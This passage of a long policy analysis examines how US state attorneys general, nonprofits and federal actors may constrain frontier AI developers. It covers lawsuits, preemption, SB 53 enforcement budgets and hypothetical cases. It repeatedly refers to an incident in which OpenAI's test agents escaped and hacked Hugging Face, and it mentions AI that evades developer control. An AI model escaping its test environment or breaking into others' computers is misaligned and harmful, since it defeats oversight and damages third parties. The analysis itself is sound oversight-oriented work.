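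The warnings that Florida and California quoted appear to have been public, so they are not evidence that anyone has used this route. The attorney general's yearly summaries of employees' reports begin in January 2027 and should give a first idea of how many reports there are.

### What the companies do

AI companies also talk to attorneys general, often with more to offer than advocates have. In November 2025 North Carolina's Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, and Utah's Derek Brown, a Republican, formed an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. They wanted to identify new risks, develop basic voluntary safeguards for developers and maintain a standing forum for discussing the technology.

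Attorneys general can use such a forum to learn how the products work before anyone gets hurt, and few of their offices could afford to hire engineers to explain them. The risk is that companies help write the standard by which the same offices later judge them. If a state accused OpenAI of carelessness, the company could point out that it had followed safeguards two attorneys general helped design.

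The task force doesn't seem to have made Brown reluctant to criticize OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's Office lists him among the 15 attorneys general who told the company in August 2026 to stop its hacking tests. Neither Utah nor North Carolina has sued OpenAI, but most states haven't, so this is weak evidence that the company benefited from the task force. The states' lawsuits don't seem to rely on any safeguards the task force may have produced.

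After the hack, OpenAI promised a technical review with outside advisers and said it would share the results with the attorneys general, according to Forkast. Under its agreement with California, its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Safety advocates have no comparable right to a meeting, so Bonta's staff may hear OpenAI's account of an incident before they hear from its critics.

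### The nonprofits' own lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, Elon Musk's AI company, in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, lists the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which works on children's safety online. The nonprofits' lawyer is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January.

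The nonprofits want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than a company's best current model (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could presumably stay online as they are. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the nonprofits also want to stop work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight. The order would have to define "more capable", which would be difficult. If a new model were better at chemistry but worse at hacking, the judge would have to decide whether the order allowed it.

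Like Bonta, the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones;
- trying to build AGI, or the still more capable AI known as superintelligence;
- putting advanced models into use despite their catastrophic risks;
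- running AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- running AI that can get out of its developer's control.

Breaking into computers is already illegal, so the nonprofits have a stronger case on that point. No California statute bans recursive self-improvement or building superintelligence. For those activities, the nonprofits argue that the companies violate state policies that favour safe frontier AI, oppose public nuisance and protect the integrity of computer systems. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. That law could matter in Bonta's case too, because OpenAI may want to argue that no human at the company directed the hack.

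Most of the evidence for future danger comes from the companies. Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and the nonprofits cited the filing two days later. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, since a company can face liability for misleading investors.

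Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world is weaker evidence. The nonprofits quote it, as did the plaintiffs in a 2023 class action who wanted a court to freeze OpenAI's products (Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*). A Hawaii resident who sued to stop ChatGPT's deployment in his state also quoted it, but conceded that Altman "was probably joking" (Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*). Neither of these earlier suits produced a freeze.

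### What private groups can do alone

Under California law, a nonprofit can ask for much the same injunction as an attorney general, but it has fewer ways to build its case.

| | Attorney general | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents before suing | Yes | No |
| Sue under the Unfair Competition Law | Yes, without any loss of the office's own | Only if it has itself lost money or property |
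| Ask for an injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Seek civil penalties | Yes | No |
| Sue directly over a public nuisance | Yes | Only if it suffered a special injury |
| Seek penalties under SB 53 | Yes | No |

The second row may decide the case. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with harms from the companies' models, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) helps them. In that case, the state's supreme court held that staff time a doctors' association spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as a loss. Time spent preparing the lawsuit would not count. The companies will probably reply that these groups exist to warn the public about dangerous technology, so the models did not divert them from their work.

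Even if the nonprofits get past that objection, a judge may refuse to supervise the AI industry. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court declined to use the Unfair Competition Law to review how a health insurer paid its contractors, because the case would have drawn it into complex economic policy. A freeze on five companies' research would raise the same concern on a much larger scale. Bonta asks for secure testing at one company, which a court could supervise more easily.

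The nonprofits have a better answer to OpenAI's objection to rules for "just one company", because they have sued five companies. They can also ask for more than an elected official might risk, and they don't have to worry about the state's tax revenue.

Bonta filed his own suit four days later, in the same court. The timing is probably a coincidence, because he had subpoenaed OpenAI in September and his complaint describes the company's replies.

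Private lawsuits can also discourage companies from slowing down. In September, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). A company that slows down under a court order would probably be safer from such a claim than one that agreed with its rivals to slow down, which gives companies that want to slow down a reason to prefer an injunction.

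No court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit by mid-November, and the companies' first responses may not be due until mid-December.

### Should advocates lead with child safety?

Advocates who care about catastrophic risk have to decide how closely to tie their cause to children and chatbots. Attorneys general already care about children, and voters understand the issue. But the offices may act on the concerns about children and ignore catastrophic risk.

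Platkin's career supports the case for starting with children. As New Jersey's attorney general, he helped lead the December 2025 letter about chatbots that feed delusions, and eleven months later he asked a court to freeze frontier development. Heat Initiative made a similar move. In the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, its chief executive, Brooke Istook, said that if companies lose control of their systems, the protections her group has spent years fighting for "won't be enough".

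Deception and public nuisance claims can also cover both chatbots and escaped agents. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October reused an approach that won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They added a demand for limits on self-improving models, as Geo News reported. Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings connected child safety to OpenAI's broader safety obligations in September 2025, when they wrote to its board about young users' deaths. They told the board that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", as quoted by MLex.

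The case against is that companies find it easiest to make concessions on child safety. Parental controls require little of OpenAI and don't restrict its training runs. The company even proposed a child-safety ballot measure in California, which Common Sense Media agreed to support in January 2026. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child-safety organizations in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure because they thought it offered too little protection and would limit families' ability to sue. Child-safety groups disagree about what to accept from OpenAI, and most have no particular reason to refuse a good deal on chatbots just because it ignores catastrophic risk.

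The pattern of enforcement partly supports the sceptics. Alabama, California and Delaware are the three states known to have subpoenaed OpenAI over the hack, and none of them has sued the company over harm to ChatGPT's young users. An office can evidently take up runaway agents without first bringing a chatbot lawsuit. Years of letters about chatbots also didn't lead any attorney general to take public action on loss of control before July 2026. The first such action came in response to the hack.

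But child-safety work hasn't clearly crowded out work on the larger risks either. Iowa's Brenna Bird led the August letter about the hack, and her October lawsuit over ChatGPT included a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Florida's motion also grew out of a chatbot case. These offices already had lawyers working on OpenAI when the hack gave them something new to allege.

A state can most easily trade away the larger demands in a settlement. Advocates who want to keep those demands would probably do better to help Iowa prove its count about agent testing, by providing expert witnesses and evidence of what secure testing costs, than to add more warnings about extinction to legal complaints that focus on teenagers.

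## Could the federal government or the courts stop attorneys general from acting?

A company has less reason to settle with a state if it expects Congress or a federal court to end the state's case. By early December 2026, neither had stopped an attorney general from acting on frontier AI. Laws written specifically for AI, such as SB 53, are the most vulnerable to being blocked. The older laws on deception and public nuisance, which California used to sue OpenAI, would survive both of the main House proposals of 2026, at least on paper.

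### Why an executive order is not enough

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject. Even where Congress does not mention state law, a court can find that a state rule is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one. For example, if a federal statute required pharmacies to keep certain records for five years and a state required them to destroy the records after two, the state rule would be preempted.

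A president alone can't stop attorneys general from acting. George W. Bush told state courts to review the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because Congress had never passed a law making that obligation binding on the states.

Executive Order 14365, which Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, uses lawsuits and funding restrictions against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge those laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify the onerous laws (Axios' *Justice Department joins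 xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). The order named only Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disfavour people by race, sex or similar traits.

In July, the FTC also asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed its law. The privacy group EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

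In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar statement by federal drug regulators, who had declared that their approval of a label blocked state lawsuits over its warnings. This was partly because the regulators had not asked the states for their views. The FTC avoided that mistake, but it would still have to show that the state law conflicts with something Congress enacted. SB 53 does not tell developers what their models may say, so the FTC's argument fits it poorly.

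Federal pressure has worked better on state legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican like the president. The bill used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

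### What the Justice Department has done

The Justice Department has sided with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in two cases against state AI laws. In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. In August it supported xAI's case against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Neither law concerns catastrophic risk, and the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

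In November the Justice Department announced that a new Super Intelligence Task Force had absorbed the old one. It focuses on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). It will also coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits over AI and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). The department could still sue California, but challenging states is now one task among several and probably a lower priority.

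### What Congress has proposed

Only Congress can clearly remove the states' powers, and several attempts to do so have failed. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a bill, and congressional leaders later left a similar measure out of that year's defence bill.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Trahan's office said the ban would cover AB 2013, California's law on training data, and parts of the state's law on labelling AI content. Federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,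 2026).

The sponsors then split up the draft and moved its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Frontier laws such as SB 53 | General consumer protection and nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban (2025) | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Blocked | Spared if it treated AI like other products |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Split into separate bills | Blocked for three years | Spared |
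| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) | In a House committee | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Spared |
| Trahan's outline (November 2026) | Full text unpublished | Stricter state laws survive | Apparently spared |

The word "new" in the FRONTIER Act could lead to a lawsuit. California would argue that SB 53 is not new because it was in force before the federal bill. A developer would answer that the sponsors want one national standard, so a state cannot keep its own.

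Trahan's bill will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and she would have to introduce it again. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few to override a veto. Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in his March 2026 framework, so he would probably resist a bill that let stricter state laws survive. Most Democrats would resist one that cancelled those laws. A deadlock would leave SB 53 in force.

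### Would the older laws really be safe?

Zweifel-Keegan points out in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on laws against unfair and deceptive practices. A clause that preserves such laws protects those suits fairly well, and no federal AI law is likely to give a company the right to mislead its customers.

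Federal law could more easily block public nuisance claims because they concern how a company behaves. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a crash sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose between airbags and other protection. The Supreme Court found that her suit would have taken away that choice and blocked it, even though the federal statute contained a clause preserving ordinary lawsuits.

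OpenAI could use the same argument against Bonta if Congress passed a law that let each developer choose how to contain its agents. A state court order requiring one particular method might conflict with that law. So a statute that seems to end only frontier laws could also weaken the claim in Bonta's suit that would do the most for safety. No such federal statute currently exists.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act already protects online services from state claims over content that other people provide, which could matter in the chatbot cases. OpenAI might invoke it, but ChatGPT writes its own replies, and the courts have not settled whether the protection covers them. Section 230 has little relevance when an AI agent breaks into a company's servers.

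### Can a state make a developer describe its risks?

A company can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution. SB 53's duty to publish is open to a free speech challenge because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The closest test is *X.AI v. Bonta*, a challenge to AB 2013.

AB 2013 requires a summary of training data covering twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that it probably compels only commercial speech, because the summary gives people facts that help them choose between AI models (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026)). Courts let states require commercial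 disclosures much more readily than political ones.

Bernal held only that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

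A win for California would help SB 53 but might not decide whether it survives, because Bernal's reasoning depends on customers who compare products. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 by comparing its training data summary to a list of ingredients, and report that xAI told the court that consumers don't care about training data. A developer could also argue that consumers don't care about a document on bioweapon thresholds, and the people who gain most from that document may never use the product.

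SB 53 requires developers to report judgements as well as facts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought this forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. On 9 November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A model's release date is a fact, like a company's own emissions, but a summary of catastrophic risk looks more like a report on financial risk.

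California has good arguments in response. Whether a model can help someone build a nerve agent is a more technical question than what counts as harmful content, and preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason to require disclosure than helping shoppers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published frameworks under SB 53 instead of challenging the law in court.

If a court struck down the duty to publish, the ban on false statements could survive, because the First Amendment does not protect a company that deceives the public. But attorneys general would lose the framework as a standard for judging a company's conduct.

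### Trade secrets

xAI also argued that AB 2013 would expose its trade secrets and take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret. He faulted the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals" instead of evidence of what made its own data special, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports. xAI can try again with better evidence.

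This attack would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A developer would have to explain why redaction was not enough.

### Interstate commerce and the Colorado suit

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that a state may not burden that trade too heavily. xAI used this argument when it sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It said the state's law would govern any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever it was built. It also said the law would force it to redesign Grok to suit the state's views on fairness (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026)). The Justice Department added that the law itself discriminated, because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity.

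No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a pause that Weiser and xAI had jointly requested. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI does not have to make that request until the state finishes writing its rules (Colorado Politics (2026), *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules*). On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on the new rules for 26 October, and enforcement was still on hold earlier that month (Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

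Most of the Colorado arguments would not apply to SB 53, which does not regulate discrimination or what a model says. The interstate commerce argument would, but the Supreme Court weakened it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped crates, even though almost all of the pork came from other states. Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI from developing models in San Francisco is much more vulnerable than a disclosure law.

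The Colorado case is more worrying because the state gave way to a lawsuit and federal pressure, leaving its law unenforced before any judge had found anything wrong with it. Bonta, by contrast, fought xAI over AB 2013 and won the first ruling. A future attorney general with less money or less interest in AI might prefer to leave a law unenforced, as Weiser did.

Minnesota also fought xAI's lawsuit, and the judge refused the company an injunction on 4 September, mainly because it had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law before suing (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed. A developer that sought an emergency order against SB 53 now would have to explain a much longer wait, because that law has been in force since January.

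### Has the bipartisan opposition held?

Attorneys general have defended their powers in each of these debates. Forty wrote to Congress to oppose the ten-year ban in 2025, and 36 opposed the second attempt that November. When 26 asked Congress to regulate AI in September 2026, they insisted that any federal law preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026)).

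The change is smaller than the falling numbers suggest. Only one Republican state attorney general seems to have signed the September letter, but the letter also asked for extensive federal regulation, which many Republicans might reject even if they want to keep their own powers. Seven Republican attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after the president had spent ten months opposing state AI rules. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Fiefia told a Washington panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith).

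The opposition is weaker on frontier laws, since Fiefia and the National Governors Association would both leave the largest risks to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act as introduced takes roughly that approach. It limits state rules on catastrophic risk but leaves state protections for minors in place. An attorney general whose AI work is mostly about chatbots could accept it without giving up much.

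### One national rule or many

One argument for a single federal rule is that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most, according to Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. His example is laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast).

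Uniformity is a better argument against having many different state chatbot laws than against SB 53. Only a handful of companies, none of them small, train models above 10^26 operations. California and New York ask them for broadly similar documents, and one well-written framework could probably satisfy both. Illinois's audits would be an extra cost, but a developer could show the same audit to every state.

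Expertise and national security are stronger reasons for federal control. The federal government can use classified information that a state lawyer would never see to test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons. It can also negotiate with other governments. The 26 attorneys general themselves asked it to take charge of safety testing.

Congress could write a national standard and let the states enforce it. Alan Butler of EPIC argues that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of overriding them. The federal children's privacy law already lets state attorneys general sue companies that break it, but a state may not sue a company over a violation while an FTC suit over it is pending. If Congress copied that rule for frontier AI, a weak federal case could block state suits over the same violation for years.

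### The FTC's inquiry and the White House accord

The FTC's current inquiry into AI companies doesn't prevent a state from investigating the same conduct. Federal and state cases often proceed at the same time. The District of Columbia sued Facebook in 2018 over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and continued its case after the FTC settled with the company for $5 billion in 2019. But a federal settlement with OpenAI might make a state judge less willing to issue further orders, especially if they conflicted with the settlement.

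The White House accord of September 2026 restricts the states even less, because a voluntary agreement cannot preempt state law. OpenAI could cite the accord's outside auditor as evidence that it takes reasonable care, but it could not use the accord to get a state's case dismissed.

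## Will enforcement stay limited to harm that has already happened?

Neither Congress nor the courts had stopped attorneys general by early December 2026, so whether they act on future dangers depends mostly on what they choose to do and can afford. Enforcement will probably keep following incidents, because an incident gives an office a reason to act and some evidence. But offices do not legally have to wait for one, and California was planning to hire SB 53 enforcement staff months before the Hugging Face hack. Attorneys general are least likely to act on dangers that stay inside a company, such as a secret model that speeds up AI research.

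### The case for pessimism

People who expect little from attorneys general can argue as follows:

1. Consumer cases start with people who have lost something, and a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims.
2. Attorneys general want results that voters can see, and nobody sees a disaster that an office prevented.
3. The evidence of future danger is inside the companies.
4. Courts impose penalties after the event, which is too late if the event is a catastrophe.

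No attorney general took public action over runaway AI until the July hack, which fits this argument. Each step of the argument still needs checking, because some steps describe the law and others describe habits that could change.

### Suing without victims

Consumer cases usually start with victims but don't have to. Oregon sued OpenAI without pointing to any incident in the state, and a developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 even if nobody gets hurt.

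States have also sued over harm that lay mostly in the future. In 2004 eight states, including California and Iowa, sued five large power producers, arguing that the companies' carbon dioxide emissions were a public nuisance. The states asked the court to cap the emissions and then lower the cap every year for at least a decade. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) because Congress had already authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate those emissions.

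Those attorneys general lost, but they were willing to spend years on a distant danger. They had broad scientific agreement behind them, though. Researchers disagree much more about AI catastrophes, so an attorney general would find a similar case harder to justify to a judge or to voters.

Victims also tell an attorney general's office where to look. For frontier AI, offices rely instead on safety staff and watchdog groups, and there are far fewer of them than unhappy customers.

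### Results that voters can see

After the hack, runaway AI became something politicians could discuss in public. At a business conference on 30 September, Bonta said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and called this "a top priority" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). His remarks don't settle much about whether enforcement will stay limited to past harm, because public attention may fade before the next incident.

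Decisions from before the hack are better evidence. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposal included new staff for the California Department of Justice, which Bonta runs. The table draws on Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 6's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) and, for antitrust, *Calif. DOJ wants to add 16 limited-term positions to antitrust staff* (Eichelberger, 2026).

| Work | New positions proposed | Cost in 2026–27 |
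|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Illegal online gambling | 3 | $1.1 million |
| Warning labels on social media | 2 | $0.6 million |
| Antitrust | 16, all temporary | $4.1 million |

The subcommittee had not approved the SB 53 positions when it met in April, so these figures show what the state thought it needed, not necessarily what it got. Still, the state proposed more people for SB 53 than for the laws on AI labels and social media warnings combined, about six months before OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face. An office that cared only about visible harm would probably have proposed more people for the other two laws.

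### Evidence inside the companies

The pessimists are mostly right that enforcement will stay limited to harm that has already happened. Bonta has subpoenaed and sued OpenAI, but his lawyers still say in the complaint that "the risk of future harm is unknown" because the company is not transparent, the Associated Press reports.

An attorney general's office can investigate before an accident happens, though. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate just because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law. California's supreme court followed that reasoning in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). Bonta could therefore ask every large developer in the state for its unredacted safety framework and the test results behind it, without accusing any of them of a violation.

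Knowing what to ask for is harder. If an investigator asks a company for "all safety records", it can send 50,000 pages. A former AI researcher might instead ask for the results of a specific test on a specific date, and would notice if the company had left out the failed runs.

### Penalties before anyone is hurt

A fine always comes after a violation, but the violation need not have caused harm. A city can fine a cinema for a blocked fire exit without waiting for a fire, and SB 53 similarly allows a penalty for a skipped safety test. An injunction can also require future precautions, such as the secure testing environments Bonta requested.

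Delay is a bigger problem. The lead paint case against ConAgra, the most useful nuisance precedent for California, began in 2000 and settled in 2019, while AI companies replace their best models within months. A judge can issue a temporary injunction much faster, but only if the state already has strong evidence, which is usually inside the company.

### What eight people can do

In August 2025 the California Department of Justice told legislators that it could not absorb the cost of enforcing SB 53. It wanted eight people for its consumer protection section, a mix of lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The whole department has nearly 6,000 positions, according to its *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025).

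Those eight people would review employees' reports, write the yearly summary for the legislature and investigate some of the richest companies in the world. They would have about $250,000 to spend on outside technical experts. The department expects experts in its social media cases to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour, and at those rates the money would buy six to twelve weeks of one expert's full-time work. In early 2026, about one hour of Anthropic's reported revenue would have paid for the whole SB 53 team for a year.

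When the department made its estimate, the bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The team may have slightly more time than it planned for because it won't have to read the reports, but it also lost a source of information.

An attorney general can mount a bigger effort when he or she wants to. In the year to June 2025, the department spent 92,212 hours and about $20.4 million on work connected with the Trump administration, mostly lawsuits. That is roughly nine times the yearly request for SB 53. Bonta can also move lawyers to the OpenAI case, but only by taking them from other work.

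How California pays for enforcement may also favour ordinary consumer cases. Encode AI (2025), a sponsor of SB 53, told legislators that a single penalty would more than cover the cost of enforcing the bill. At the time, the maximum penalty was $10 million. Legislators then cut it to $1 million, so the state would need three maximum penalties a year to break even.

The governor proposed to fund the SB 53 team from the state's general budget, and the staff for AI labels and social media warnings from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which holds penalties from consumer cases. Those penalties can therefore help fund further consumer work, while the SB 53 team needs legislators to keep funding it.

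Legislators have been cautious about this kind of spending. A 2025 bill, SB 69, would have required the attorney general to set up a team of AI experts and report on its work every year, but it stalled in committee that August (CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025)). Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Bonta has been building an AI accountability programme anyway. Because no law requires the programme, his successor could close it.

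The Department of Technology advises the legislature on whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It was due to get one permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary help, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026).

California's figures are unusually detailed, and few other states have anything similar to count. Texas set up a team in 2024 to enforce its privacy laws, and New York has a Bureau of Internet and Technology, but neither state created its unit for frontier AI. Smaller offices depend on outside lawyers, as the eight states that sued OpenAI in October did. If those lawyers earn a share of what the states recover, as is common, they have more reason to seek money for past harm than to seek an order about testing.

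### Science fiction and the end of civilization

Attorneys general talk about extreme risk in very different ways. When Bonta announced his lawsuit, he said stories about the hack had "evoked science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. In a court filing, Florida's James Uthmeier accused OpenAI of "potentially civilization-ending endeavors".

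Bonta rejected the idea that the hack was mysterious, but he still treated the danger as real, warning in the same statement that the "scope and frequency" of the risk would increase without better safeguards, CBS News reports. His approach also helps him in court, because judges have heard many cases about companies that cut corners, and he can win without persuading a judge that AI might end civilization. Uthmeier made his own job harder by claiming such high stakes, although he did so partly by quoting the industry's warnings.

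For accidents like the hack, the attorney general's motive hardly matters, because a judge's order to seal off OpenAI's test machines would make them just as secure whatever the attorney general believed.

Whether an attorney general worries about carelessness or catastrophe matters more when a company is careful. Suppose a developer tests its models in perfectly isolated environments, monitors every agent, and still builds something extremely dangerous. An attorney general who thinks the problem is carelessness would have no complaint, but one who worries about catastrophe would. Florida's request for independent approval of new models would cover this company, but California's request for secure testing would not.

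The motive also affects what an office does when it runs short of time or money. In the same month that Uthmeier asked for limits on new models, he called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (WLRN), so the limits may be what he gives up first. Bonta avoids talk of catastrophe, but he has less to drop because his whole case is about how OpenAI develops and tests models.

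Three invented cases, none involving an accident, show how far an attorney general's powers go.

### A broken framework and no incident

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that outside experts will test every new model for a month before release. It then releases a model after only a week of testing, and nothing goes wrong.

The office might learn of this without a subpoena, because a large developer must describe the role of outside evaluators in the report it publishes with a new model. If the description is vague, the office could demand the experts' contract and emails. A safety employee could also report the broken promise.

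This is the easiest of the three cases because the state would have to prove only that the company made the promise and broke it. The penalty could reach $1 million. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state could also ask a judge to make the company finish the tests, and perhaps to suspend the model until it did. The order would not help for long if the company then published a weaker framework and followed that. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project made a similar point about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, saying that SB 53 lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" (Nolan).

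That complaint is the closest real example, although OpenAI disputes that it broke any promise. Ten months later, the attorney general had announced nothing. SB 53 sets no deadline for suing, but California generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty under a statute. If a court applied that rule, the state might lose its chance to fine OpenAI under SB 53 in February 2027. The state has four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

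### A model that could help make biological weapons

Suppose a company discovers that a model it has released can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The company has filters that block most such requests, and nobody is known to have misused the model.

The state might not find out for months. A developer must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but this discovery came after the release. It isn't a critical safety incident either, because no one has been harmed. The company would probably have to disclose the problem in its next model's report only if that model had it too. An employee could tell the attorney general sooner, and he could then demand the test results.

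SB 53 does not ban models that can help make weapons. A company would violate the law if it promised stronger safeguards for such a model and didn't install them, or if it kept telling the public that its models posed no such risk. Otherwise the state would have to rely on public nuisance law and argue that the model endangers everyone. The strength of that argument would depend a lot on how well the model's filters worked, and the state would have a strong case if students were getting past them in an afternoon.

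At trial, the state would have to prove that the model gives dangerous instructions while keeping those instructions out of the public record, so the judge would probably seal much of the evidence. Federal scientists might know more about the danger than any witness California could hire, but they might not be free to testify.

A judge could order the company to improve its filters, check the identity of people who ask about pathogens, or withdraw the model until it is fixed. None of this would work if the company had published the model's weights, because thousands of people could already have copies. The best time to act would be before release, but that is when the state is least likely to know about the danger.

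The attorney general's office would probably call the company before suing. Few companies would want to publicly defend leaving such a model online, so the office might get most of what it wanted within days, though voters would not see this success.

### A secret model that speeds up research

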